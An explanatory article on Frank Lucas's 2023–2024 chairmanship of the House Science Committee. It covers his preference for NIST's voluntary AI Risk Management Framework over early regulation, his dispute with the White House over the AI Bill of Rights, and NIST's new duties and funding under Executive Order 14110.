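# Frank Lucas as House Science Committee chair: artificial intelligence and NIST, 2023–2024

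## Frank Lucas, the House Science Committee and NIST

Frank Lucas, a Republican from Oklahoma, chaired the US House of Representatives Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the Science Committee) from January 2023 to January 2025. He wanted the United States to manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) first through voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory in the Commerce Department, and he warned against early regulation. His main example was the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. A law that Lucas had helped introduce required NIST to write it.

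### Lucas's route to the chair

Lucas won election to the House in 1994. He chaired the Agriculture Committee from 2011 to 2015 and led the passage of the 2014 Farm Bill. On the Science Committee, he served as vice chairman and then, from 2019, as ranking member, the most senior member from the minority party. His Republican colleagues elected him chairman in January 2023. In a statement that House Science Committee Republicans issued that day, the subjects he listed included supply chains for advanced technologies, space, energy research and threats from the Chinese Communist Party. He also promised oversight of the money that Democrats had given to federal agencies, but he did not mention AI.

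A party rule ended Lucas's chairmanship. House Republicans may lead a committee for at most three terms, with occasional exceptions (The Texas Tribune, 2026), and terms as ranking member count toward that limit. Lucas had served two terms as ranking member and one as chairman, so he had reached his six-year limit as the committee's top Republican (Zhang, *Congress Fills Out Leadership of Science Committees*, 2025). He therefore had only one two-year Congress to pursue his views on AI as chairman.

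His office's *Lucas Enters Race for Financial Services Gavel* (2024) announced in April 2024 that he was running to lead the Financial Services Committee instead. Party leaders chose French Hill of Arkansas that December. The Hill's *Hill to Chair House Financial Services Committee* (2024) reports that Lucas was eliminated on the first ballot. Brian Babin of Texas took over the Science Committee, and Cama's *House GOP taps Brian Babin to lead Science Committee* (2024) notes that he was the only candidate. Lucas left the Science Committee altogether and returned to the Agriculture Committee.

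### What the chair controls

A House committee chair largely decides how the committee spends its time. The chair calls hearings, where witnesses testify and answer members' questions, and markups, where members amend bills and vote on whether to send them to the full House. A bill the chair keeps off the markup agenda usually goes no further.

The chair can also write oversight letters, which ask an agency to explain itself by a given date. In his first month as chair, Lucas and James Comer of Kentucky, the Republican chairman of the Oversight Committee, wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) about its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding document that they considered inconsistent with NIST's work. They asked for a reply by January 31, 2023, according to OK Energy Today's *Rep. Lucas charges White House with ignoring congressional AI standards*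 (2023). Such a letter cannot force an agency to change course. The committee has a stronger claim to information from NIST, because federal law requires NIST's director to keep it "fully and currently informed" about everything the institute does.

The Science Committee chair has limited power over NIST's funding because Congress funds programs in two steps. The committee writes NIST's authorizations, which permit programs and may cap their spending, but other committees handle the appropriations that provide the money. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, Congress authorized $64 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2021, rising each year to $93.7 million in 2025, or about $391 million over the five years. NIST could not spend any of it until Congress also passed an appropriation.

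At a hearing on NIST's budget on May 10, 2023, Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, described leaking roofs and burst pipes that had ruined millions of dollars' worth of equipment. She said the committee ought to press for repairs, "although we don't do the appropriations" (House Science Committee, *An Overview of the Budget Proposal for the National Institute of Standards*, hearing transcript, 2024). Lucas, too, could try to give NIST new duties by law, but he had to persuade others to pay for them.

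### NIST and the idea of "industry's laboratory"

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and gave it its present name in 1988. Lucas told the May 2023 hearing that the founders wanted to help American industry compete when the country's measurement infrastructure lagged behind that of other nations. NIST does not regulate companies, but keeps the national standards of measurement and helps companies develop ways of measuring their products. It also coordinates federal agencies' use of technical standards, preferring those that private bodies have agreed by consensus.

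Lucas called NIST "industry's laboratory" when he congratulated the agency in January 2023 and again at the May hearing. The phrase has a good basis in the statute, in which Congress gave NIST the purpose of enhancing "the competitiveness of American industry", but it is incomplete. The same chapter of the U.S. Code also lists public safety among the things NIST's measurements support, and includes labor organizations, professional societies and educational institutions among those NIST should serve.

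NIST's work on AI can affect a company in several ways, and the debates of 2023 and 2024 are hard to follow without distinguishing them. Suppose a company sells software that screens job applications, and people want to know how often it gets an application wrong. A measurement standard would specify which test applications to run through the software, what counts as an error, and how to report the result. An employer could then compare the error rates of two rival products, but the standard would not set an acceptable error rate.

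Voluntary guidance goes further and might recommend that the company run the test before release, repeat it while customers use the product, and keep a record. A company that ignores this advice breaks no law. An employer could still refuse to buy software without a test result, which would give the company a commercial reason to run the test, but not a legal one. A mandate is a law that requires the company to run the test, or to keep its error rate below some limit, with a penalty for failing to comply. The test itself may be the same in all of these cases.

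Voluntary guidance can also become mandatory without NIST rewriting it. A bill introduced by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026), would make NIST's voluntary framework compulsory for the federal government's own use of AI. It would not bind private companies, although firms that sell AI to the government would probably be affected.

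### The National AI Initiative Act of 2020

Lucas's part in the framework began three years before he became chairman. On March 12, 2020, Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas, the Democrat who then chaired the committee, introduced the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act with Lucas and four other members, making three sponsors from each party. Lucas argued for the bill on economic grounds, saying in the announcement from House Science Committee Republicans (2020) that the United States would lose its "narrow global advantage" in AI without a broad national strategy.

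Most of the bill concerned research and coordination. A one-page summary by House Science Committee Democrats, *H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), describes a committee to coordinate AI research, standards and education across agencies, an office under OSTP to support that committee, and an outside advisory committee. Congress passed the legislation as part of the annual defense bill, and it became law on January 1, 2021.

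The law also gave NIST two years to work with other public and private organizations on a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". Congress was fairly specific about the contents. NIST had to:

- provide standards, guidelines and best practices for building trustworthy AI systems, assessing them and reducing their risks;
- establish common definitions for properties such as safety, privacy, fairness and explainability;
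- supply case studies of organizations putting the framework to use;
- draw on industry best practices and on standards that private bodies had agreed by consensus;
- avoid requiring anyone to use particular technology products or services.

Congress, with Lucas among the sponsors, therefore chose to make the framework voluntary, and NIST had no authority to decide otherwise. The law predates the release of ChatGPT by almost two years, and both parties supported it at a time when few members were proposing binding rules for AI in general. Members who agreed in 2020 that NIST should write voluntary guidance did not thereby commit to the view that guidance would be enough.

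### How NIST drafted the framework

NIST opened the process on July 29, 2021 with a public request for information. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) then lists a workshop in October 2021, a concept paper in December, a first draft and second workshop in March 2022, and a second draft and third workshop in October 2022. The public could comment on the concept paper and both drafts. NIST released the finished framework on January 26, 2023, 25 days after the two-year mark in the law. That March, it released the first complete version of a companion Playbook, which suggests concrete actions.

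Lucas valued this procedure highly. In his message for the launch, *Lucas Congratulates NIST on Launch of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), he argued that NIST's "transparent, bottom-up approach" made the practices useful to the many kinds of people who build and use AI. Democrats on the committee praised it too. Lofgren noted that NIST had done the work with limited resources and "only a handful of staff".

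Open drafting gives some reason to expect that companies will find the advice workable, since they had several chances to object to it, but it is weaker evidence that the advice reduces harm. NIST acknowledged this in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), where it left evaluating the framework's effectiveness, including how to measure any improvement in AI systems, to future work.

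### What an organization does with it

The framework treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Under the framework, a trustworthy system is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. The practical part consists of four functions, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage. The company with the job-screening software might apply them as follows.

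Under *govern*, on which everything else depends, the company makes particular people responsible for AI risks, trains them, and holds senior executives accountable for the decisions. It also keeps an inventory of its AI systems, plans how to retire them safely, and decides how much risk it is willing to bear.

Under *map*, the company records what the software is for, where customers will use it, which laws apply and who could be harmed by a mistake, including job applicants, who never use the software themselves. It also examines components bought from other firms, the software's likely benefits and the likely consequences of errors. By the end, it should know enough to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead.

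*Measure* is the function closest to NIST's traditional work. The company picks metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and tests the software in conditions like those in which employers will use it. It checks for bias against groups of applicants. People who did not build the software take part in the assessment. The company also records any risks it cannot measure.

Under *manage*, the company ranks the risks it has found and decides whether to reduce, transfer (through insurance, for example), avoid or accept each one. It watches the software after release, keeps a way to switch it off, and tells affected people about incidents and errors.

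NIST expects organizations to repeat the cycle as systems and uses change. They can also draw up profiles of their current and desired practices, then plan how to close the gap. The recommendations are not a checklist, so some organizations may apply all of them and others only a few. Bhavin Shah, the chief executive of the AI company Moveworks, described roughly this kind of use when he told a House Oversight Committee hearing that the document contains "a lot of recommendations that we actually follow", News From The States reported.

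The most important omission from NIST's framework is a limit on acceptable risk. Under the framework, organizations should follow existing laws and sector rules where there are any, and otherwise define their own reasonable tolerance. If no such rule covers job-screening software, the company could carry out all four functions carefully, find that its product wrongly rejects one in ten qualified applicants, decide that this rate is acceptable, and still be using the framework as NIST intended. Another company with the same test result could decide that the rate is too high.

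NIST also acknowledged that there was no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk and trustworthiness, that developers could oversimplify or game the existing metrics, and that laboratory results might not match real use. This partly supports Lucas's argument, because a legal limit is hard to enforce when nobody agrees how to measure compliance. But it also complicates his argument, because a company following voluntary guidance has to rely on the same unsettled metrics, and outsiders have less chance to check its work. At the May 2023 hearing, Lofgren called voluntary standards critical but feared that, with AI moving so fast, voluntary guardrails would be "too little too late".

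### Main events of 2023 and 2024

- January 2023: Lucas becomes chairman. He and Comer write to OSTP about the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.
- January 26, 2023: NIST releases the AI Risk Management Framework.
- May 10, 2023: The Science Committee holds its hearing on NIST's budget.
- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which gives NIST several AI tasks with deadlines. The AI Safety Institute at NIST follows.
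- April 12, 2024: Lucas announces his bid for the Financial Services chair.
- September 2024: The Science Committee approves a group of AI bills at markup.
- December 2024: House Republicans choose Babin to lead the Science Committee from January 2025.

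## Voluntary guidance and the case against early regulation

Lucas made his case for voluntary guidance in several statements during 2023. Taken together, they amount to roughly this argument:

1. American leadership in AI is a national interest, and the lead over China is narrowing.
2. Strict rules could slow American developers, especially if Congress writes them before anyone knows how to measure the risks.
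3. NIST can help supply the missing tools by drafting guidance openly with industry, universities and government.
4. Guidance should therefore come first, and Congress should approach any new requirements carefully.

### The lead over China

Lucas spoke most fully about China on June 22, 2023, when he opened a House Science Committee hearing on AI. According to the committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he cited a Stanford study that ranked universities by the number of AI papers they published. Nine of the top ten were in China, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came tenth. Chinese papers also received nearly the same share of citations as American ones. Lucas expected the country that led in commercial and military uses of AI to gain a decisive economic and geopolitical advantage.

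Lucas said the Chinese Communist Party was investing billions through state funds, naming "national AI champions" and giving start-ups tax breaks. But he said the United States "cannot and should not try to copy China's playbook" (The Washington Times, 2023). He wanted Congress to invest strategically, train workers and set "proper safeguards without overregulation".

Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agreed that China was a peer in AI but gave less weight to the paper counts. He told the committee that papers are easy to count and that a country with more than four times the American population will tend to produce more of them. He wanted to look at patents, investment, talent and job postings as well.

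Even if the American lead is narrowing, regulation would not necessarily narrow it further. Murdick pointed out that the Chinese government was passing very restrictive rules on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because it feared losing control of their output. He warned against letting fear of China deter American oversight. Jason Matheny, the president of the research organization RAND, thought the United States could lose its lead if it had too little oversight. In his view, a major AI accident might set back the industry as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power, whereas government safety testing had helped American aviation and pharmaceutical firms win customers' trust.

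Rumman Chowdhury, a Harvard fellow who had led work on algorithmic accountability at Twitter, said that in her consulting career, when large companies decided against using an AI system, it was almost always because they could not predict what it would do or tell whether it would break the law. This is one consultant's experience, and it supports clear expectations more than mandates in particular, since good voluntary standards might also reassure companies. Still, it is a reason to doubt that every rule slows adoption.

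### Rules before measurements

In an October 2023 statement on the House Science Committee's website, Lucas argued that Congress should not rush to regulate before it knew what tools and resources it would need. Self-driving vehicles are one example. Shahin Farshchi, an investor at Lux Capital, had testified in June that they were perhaps 98% safe and needed to be 99.999% safe. Regulators could eventually require the vehicles to crash less often than human drivers. But engineers did not yet know all the ways the vehicles fail, so a test written too early might check for the wrong failures.

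Lofgren had a similar worry about licensing, which would require developers to get the government's permission. She said Congress often did not know enough to design such a system, and she seemed to prefer registration, which would let outsiders examine AI systems without making developers wait for approval.

Murdick gave the hearing's most concrete example of a rule that hurt American firms. After the United States restricted satellite companies' dealings with China, he said, Japanese and European competitors developed technology free of American arms-export rules and took part of the market. But that was a trade restriction, so it is little evidence of how safety rules would affect American firms. Murdick concluded from it that Congress should monitor its policies and adjust them.

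In October, Lucas called the European Union's approach "particularly prescriptive" and urged caution about strict rules at home, but he gave no comparable example and did not name a European requirement or estimate its cost. He also said that the United States must not fall too far behind other nations, apparently in managing AI's risks as well.

Lucas proposed building on NIST's framework instead. In his January message, published by the House Science Committee, he said he expected its "standards and evaluation methods" to help keep the country at the forefront of trustworthy AI. At the May hearing he also cited NIST's research and its new online resource center. Relying on the framework is the weakest step in his argument, because the framework left open how to measure many of the risks. It gave companies a procedure for looking for measurements, but much of the science Lucas wanted before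 regulation had yet to be done.

### How far his skepticism went

Lucas wrote in October that he was "not arguing that we shouldn't regulate the development of AI at all", and asked that Congress approach new requirements "methodically and openly". He complained that senators were avoiding the normal committee process by meeting large technology companies confidentially, and that the White House was issuing reports, bills of rights and executive orders "somewhat haphazardly" when it could have been building on NIST's work.

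These complaints are about procedure and don't show which rules he would have accepted. His questions on June 22 were more specific. He told Matheny that many agencies could already regulate AI within their own fields. The Department of Transportation, for example, could set performance benchmarks for self-driving vehicles on American roads. He asked how this approach compared with broad restrictions on developing or deploying AI.

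The question suggests that Lucas was comfortable with some mandates if existing agencies applied them to particular uses of AI. For example, an agency that enforces employment law might limit discriminatory errors in job-screening software, while the developer of the underlying model would not need a license. This is an inference, since Lucas asked about the approach but did not formally endorse it.

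Clément Delangue, the chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, liked the idea. He compared AI to software, which he thought governments should regulate in its final uses. Matheny saw a gap in this approach because people may not know the dangerous uses of the largest general-purpose models in advance. He said someone therefore has to test the models themselves before release. Lucas did not pursue the point and asked Delangue how Congress could avoid stifling innovation. Murdick had said in his opening statement that licensing AI software would probably require new powers for existing agencies, and perhaps a new body to cover what they missed.

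Regulation by use has remained popular. A bipartisan House task force led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, both members of Lucas's committee, later favored incremental regulation by sector, according to ASME's *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Report*. In January 2026, President Trump's OSTP director, Michael Kratsios, told the Science Committee that he wanted a "use-case sector-specific approach", according to MeriTalk's *Trump AI Plan Faces Lawmaker Skepticism Over State Preemption*. The problem Matheny raised about general-purpose models also applies to these proposals.

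### The dispute over the AI Bill of Rights

Lucas's preference for NIST had already brought him into conflict with the White House. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy had published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, three months before NIST finished its AI Risk Management Framework. The Blueprint's five principles were safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative.

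Staff for Lucas and Comer discussed the document with OSTP on a call in December 2022, according to Akin Gump's *House GOP Leaders Voice Concerns about Conflicting Guidance on AI* (2023). The two chairmen followed up with a letter to OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar, which ExecutiveGov dates to January 19, 2023. MeriTalk counted 17 questions in it. They asked whom OSTP had worked with, what its policy goals were, whether it had coordinated with NIST, and whether it had consulted interested groups repeatedly as the text developed. Their main complaints were that the documents conflicted, above all in how they defined AI, and that OSTP's process had been less open than NIST's.

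#### Did the definitions conflict?

Committee spokesperson Heather Vaughan said the chairmen's primary concern was "conflicting definitions," according to FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe ‘conflicting definitions’ in NIST AI framework*. She feared that competing guidance would "muddy the waters" for organizations trying to choose the best practices.

The definitions differ. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for given objectives, and adds that such systems operate "with varying levels of autonomy". OSTP wrote instead about "automated systems", meaning almost any use of computation to make or aid decisions. Its fuller definition, which Litigation Conferences quotes, includes systems that use statistics or other data processing but excludes passive computing infrastructure.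 OSTP's principles apply only to systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services.

Suppose a credit union ranks loan applicants with a spreadsheet that adds points for income and subtracts points for debt, and a loan officer works down the list. The Blueprint clearly covers the spreadsheet because it aids a decision about credit, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Examples of Automated Systems* mentions loan allocation algorithms and credit scoring. It is less clear whether NIST's definition covers it. The spreadsheet generates something like a recommendation, but a fixed formula has little or no autonomy, and few people would call it AI.

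The two documents cover overlapping categories, but neither category contains the other. Both documents would apply if the credit union replaced the formula with a model trained on past repayments. Software that predicts when a factory machine will need repair would probably fall under NIST's definition alone, since it need not affect anyone's rights or opportunities.

*Applying the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), explains OSTP's choice on the grounds that the harms occur "even with less technologically sophisticated tools". For example, an applicant whom a credit union wrongly rejects is harmed just as much if the error came from a spreadsheet.

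The chairmen also claimed that the documents set out different principles of trustworthiness. NIST's own comparison, a draft table called the *Crosswalk*, is evidence against a serious conflict. It matches safety with OSTP's safe and effective systems, explainability with notice and explanation, privacy with data privacy, and fairness with protection from algorithmic discrimination, but it lists no match for OSTP's human alternative.

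OSTP and NIST had a larger difference in approach. OSTP described what people should be able to expect, including independent evaluations that developers publish whenever possible, while NIST described how an organization should manage risk and mostly let the organization decide how much to accept. A credit union could follow NIST's advice and still fall short of OSTP's principles. But it could also follow both, because OSTP asked for more in some places without contradicting NIST.

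#### OSTP's reply

Alondra Nelson, OSTP's deputy director for science and society, spoke at the launch of NIST's framework a week after the date on the letter. In remarks OSTP published, she called the framework and the Blueprint "complementary frameworks". OSTP had contributed to NIST's framework, which covered a wide range of risks, and NIST had helped OSTP with the Blueprint, which focused on threats to people's rights.

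Prabhakar wrote back to the chairmen that "these documents are not contradictory", according to FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends ‘conflicting’ AI frameworks released by Biden admin*. She explained that the Blueprint did not define AI and covered the broader set of automated systems. She added that both documents would protect intellectual property when outsiders evaluated an AI system.

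Lucas was not satisfied, and told FedScoop in August 2023 that "any discrepancies" between NIST's guidance and other White House documents could confuse industry and make trustworthy AI harder to develop. In January, he and Comer had made the stronger claim that the documents conflicted "in numerous instances". The August claim was easier to defend because Prabhakar had conceded that the documents differed in scope.

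The difference probably did little practical harm while both documents were voluntary. Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) notes that neither carried penalties or rewards for adoption. The credit union might have to work out which advice applied to its spreadsheet, but it would not face incompatible legal duties. Nicole Foster, who led AI policy at Amazon's cloud business, told FedScoop that she saw inconsistencies but doubted they had large implications, because definitions really matter once they create legal requirements or liability.

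Lucas did have some reason to look ahead. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) says that it is nonbinding, but also that it should inform policy where existing law gives no guidance, and that some of its protections would require new laws. If later lawmakers copied its broad definition, the credit union's spreadsheet might become a regulated system. That would have been a good reason to debate the definition before it became law, though it does not make the two documents contradictory.

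#### Was OSTP's process less open?

The complaint about process is better supported. OSTP spent a year gathering views through panel discussions, listening sessions, meetings, a formal request for information and a public email address. NIST also published drafts for comment, whereas OSTP's account of its consultation mentions no public draft. The chairmen acknowledged the year of consultation but argued that NIST's process was "longer and much more rigorous, transparent, and open". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had already complained in its October 2022 *Letter to Director Prabhakar*, under the heading "The Process Was Not Stakeholder Driven".

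OSTP had little need for several rounds of technical comment to state the principle that people should not face discrimination by algorithms. But it also published a handbook with detailed steps for putting its principles into practice, and a public draft of the handbook could have let developers and people affected by their systems point out unclear or unworkable steps.

### Lofgren's objection

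Lofgren's objection in May 2023 was about speed. Her written statement in the House Science Committee's transcript used the phrase "too little too late". In her spoken remarks, she was milder, praising NIST's process but worrying that the guidelines might not keep up with an industry that was "roaring ahead".

Lucas's argument is a partial answer to this, because binding rules can fall behind too, and a bad law may be harder to correct than bad guidance. Lofgren accepted some of this in June, when she said regulation might be necessary but had to leave room for innovation. The Biden administration was also relying on voluntary measures that summer. An OSTP spokesperson defending its record to FedScoop cited voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies.

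But NIST took 18 months to produce the framework, partly because of the open process of workshops and drafts that Lucas admired. There is also little in his argument about companies that read the guidance and ignore it. Existing agencies might act where they have authority, and customers might switch to other companies, but Matheny had explained why regulating particular uses might not be enough for general-purpose models.

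Witnesses and members at the June hearing suggested several measures between pure guidance and broad restrictions:

- Lieu asked about making federal contractors go through NIST's framework. Matheny wanted to go further and have cloud companies with federal contracts impose safety testing on their own customers. He compared this to the Common Rule, under which research organizations with federal contracts must extend protections for human subjects to their partners.
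- Matheny proposed that companies report very large training runs, such as those using more than 10^26 computing operations.
- Murdick suggested tracking harms through incident reports, so that policymakers could learn where AI systems were failing.

Some of these proposals are mandates, but they fit Lucas's reasoning better than licensing does. If Congress should wait because it knows too little, mandatory reporting of tests or incidents could shorten the wait without requiring anyone to settle on an acceptable error rate first. Lucas did not take up any of these proposals at the hearing.

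### Who uses the framework?

Whether voluntary guidance does "too little" depends partly on how many organizations follow it. Lucas said in January and May 2023 that he looked forward to seeing organizations adopt the framework. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called it the "gold standard" in April 2023, and FedScoop described it as popular with the technology industry.

Later evidence mostly concerns governments and standards bodies. By January 2025 the State Department had published a companion guide on AI and human rights, and the framework was available in Japanese and Arabic, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* also includes an October 2023 comparison with Singapore's AI testing framework and a September 2024 comparison with material from Japan's AI Safety Institute. People in several countries evidently thought it useful to relate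 NIST's framework to their own work.

None of this measures how many companies use the framework. Companies do not have to tell NIST whether they have adopted it, or how much of it. A useful survey would have to distinguish a lender that tests its software before every release from one that only mentions the framework on its website.

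## Executive Order 14110, the AI Safety Institute and NIST's capacity

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, giving NIST a series of new AI assignments with deadlines. NIST had spent 18 months on the AI Risk Management Framework and now had about nine months to produce several more pieces of guidance. Lucas was glad the White House recognized NIST's expertise, but he doubted such a small agency could do the work in time without neglecting its other duties.

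### What NIST had to do

Most of the deadlines in the order, which the Federal Register (2023) published in full, run from the day of signing. Converted to calendar dates, NIST's main tasks were:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| April 27, 2024 (180 days) | Start working with industry on ways for companies that make DNA to order to screen purchases for dangerous sequences |
| July 26, 2024 (270 days) | Write a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content |
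| July 26, 2024 | Write a similar companion to NIST's guidance on secure software development |
| July 26, 2024 | Launch an initiative on benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| July 26, 2024 | Write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or misbehave, and help make testing environments available |
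| October 29, 2024 (365 days) | Write guidelines on evaluating differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing individuals |
| 90 days after White House guidance on federal AI use | Develop tools to help agencies follow that guidance |

NIST also had to help the State Department with a playbook on AI in developing countries. The Commerce Department had 240 days to produce a report on labeling and detecting AI-generated content, and 270 days to produce a plan for international work on AI standards.

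NIST still had no power to regulate, but some federal mandates would now draw on its guidance. Biden told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidelines. The initial threshold for most models was 10^26 computing operations, the figure Jason Matheny of RAND had suggested to Lucas's committee in June. Biden also wanted the Department of Homeland Security to build NIST's framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and other officials to take steps toward making at least parts of those guidelines mandatory. Lucas preferred voluntary guidance, but he did not object to these measures in his May 2024 statement on NIST's priorities.

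### The origin of the AI Safety Institute

A December 2023 press release from Science Committee leaders, the Office of Representative Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), describes the AI Safety Institute as "established in" the order. This appears to be a mistake, because the sections that set out NIST's tasks do not mention an institute. In her testimony to the committee, *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond* (2024), NIST director Laurie Locascio dated the institute's announcement to November, which was after the order was signed. Lucas later gave the date as November 1.

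The institute took on work that the order had assigned to NIST, such as writing guidelines for testing advanced models. But it was created by an administrative decision, so a later administration could reorganize or close it without asking Congress. That helps explain why Lucas's committee later considered a bill to establish the institute in law.

The institute got its first director on February 7, 2024. By May, NIST was working with more than 200 companies, researchers and civil society groups. By the end of the year, it had also worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024).

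### The letter of December 14, 2023

The committee's first dispute with NIST over the institute was about research grants. On November 2, three days after Biden signed the order, NIST staff told committee staff they planned to fund AI safety research at two outside groups. Committee spokesperson Heather Vaughan said there was no apparent competition or public notice, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a December 2023 Politico report. She also said NIST had not mentioned the plans at a public listening session on November 17 or at a briefing for congressional staff on December 11.

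Lucas, Lofgren and the leaders of two subcommittees, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, then wrote to Locascio. Mike Collins of Georgia and Haley Stevens of Michigan led the research and technology subcommittee, and Jay Obernolte of California and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina led investigations and oversight. The six asked for a briefing on how the institute would award money, and said that "scientific merit and transparency must remain a paramount consideration".

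The complaint about process was strong. NIST had told the committee about a specific plan, then did not mention it on two occasions when people would have expected to hear about it. A competition would also have let other researchers challenge NIST's choice before the agency spent the money.

The signers also criticized AI safety research more broadly. They said its findings were "often self-referential" and lacked the improvements that come from expert criticism, and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* adds that they wanted to avoid funding invalid evaluation methods or research that companies kept secret.

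The letter's footnotes included a RAND report on whether advanced AI models increase biological risks, which the signers cited as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. The lack of review supports part of their criticism, since outside reviewers might have caught weaknesses in the report. But it doesn't show that the findings were wrong, or that the researchers mainly cited one another. Even a bad report would be weak evidence about a whole field. The signers would have needed something like a survey of how AI safety papers are reviewed, or several examples of influential results that failed when others checked them.

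RAND was also one of the two groups NIST planned to fund, according to an AI researcher and a technology company's policy specialist who spoke to Politico. Vaughan would not confirm or deny this. RAND had contributed heavily to the executive order and had received over $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism. Critics of that movement think it overemphasizes catastrophic risks from AI. The two sources said these ties and RAND's focus on existential risk worried the committee. If they were right, the dispute was about both which risks NIST should study and how carefully researchers studied them.

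A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions. This could mean that the committee had changed NIST's mind, or that the November plan had never been firm. Lucas did not raise the awards again in the written questions he sent NIST after its May 2024 budget hearing.

The signers also said that developing good tests of trustworthiness for successive language models "could itself take years". This is a good reason not to rush NIST. But it complicates Lucas's argument in October that Congress should hold off on regulation until such tests exist, because Congress might have to wait years.

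### Lucas's objections in May 2024

Lucas gave his fullest assessment of NIST's new role on May 22, 2024, about nine weeks before the 270-day deadline. In the *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas* (2024), he said he was pleased to see the administration "acknowledging and applauding NIST's expertise". But he worried that NIST's resources were "spread exceptionally thin", so the new tasks might take "focus away from core NIST programs". He also worried that the deadlines put NIST under pressure when it could not "afford to fumble". He repeated a line from the December letter almost word for word, saying the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right".

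Other Republicans disputed the order's legal basis. In March 2024, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, who chaired a House Oversight subcommittee, held a hearing called *White House Overreach on AI*. She objected that Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a law for securing critical goods in emergencies, to make AI developers report to the government. She called this "quite frankly, illegal" and cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general. Lucas had criticized the White House's approach as haphazard in October 2023, but he raised no legal objection in his May statement. Mace's argument was about the reporting requirement, so he could welcome NIST's tasks even if he agreed with her.

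His phrase "core NIST programs" is ambiguous, because in the same statement he listed AI among the research areas that NIST, as "industry's lab", should prioritize, along with quantum information, microelectronics, manufacturing and cybersecurity. Locascio's *Intersections of AI Work at NIST* (2024) likewise treats AI in measurement science as one of three pillars of NIST's AI work, beside the institute and a separate AI innovation lab. Lucas was presumably worried about long-standing services such as calibration and the cybersecurity database, but in his statement he did not name any program that had already lost people or money to AI.

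### The $50 million request

For fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024, the administration requested $50 million for NIST's AI work. Lucas asked NIST in writing to explain the "$50 million price tag" for the institute. NIST (2024) answered that $40.1 million would go to the institute and $9.9 million to NIST's laboratories. The request was $41.7 million more than before, which implies that NIST had been spending about $8 million on this work.

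NIST said it needed the money to recruit experts and build tools, datasets and places to test models. The institute would begin with a pilot program for testing the most advanced models before release, then make it more reliable. It would also write voluntary guidelines and develop tests for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cyber operations and chemical and biological weapons. These plans do not explain why the institute would cost $40.1 million. An estimate of staff numbers and computing costs would have answered Lucas better.

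The request came to about 5% of the $975 million that the administration wanted for NIST's scientific and technical research, and about a sixth of what it wanted for NIST's buildings. If Congress had granted all of it, the institute would not have had to take money from other programs.

Congress provided much less. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) reports that four senators, two from each party, had asked appropriators for $10 million to set up the institute. Obernolte and Stevens led a similar House letter in February 2024. The Office of Representative Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024) lists Lofgren and three other members as signers, but not Lucas. His absence doesn't show that he opposed the money.

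NIST received permission to spend up to $10 million a year on the institute, according to Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter* (2025). The permission came without extra money, so NIST had to fund the institute from a shrinking budget.

### Cuts, buildings and the vulnerability database

Congress cut NIST's programs by about 10% in fiscal 2024. The agency's main research account lost $33 million, after adjusting for earmarks for outside projects. Locascio told the May hearing that NIST had frozen hiring, taken on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and scaled back some programs, as Taylor reports in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (2024). NIST also withheld the last $3.8 million it had planned to give a university center for forensic statistics, and attributed the decision entirely to the budget.

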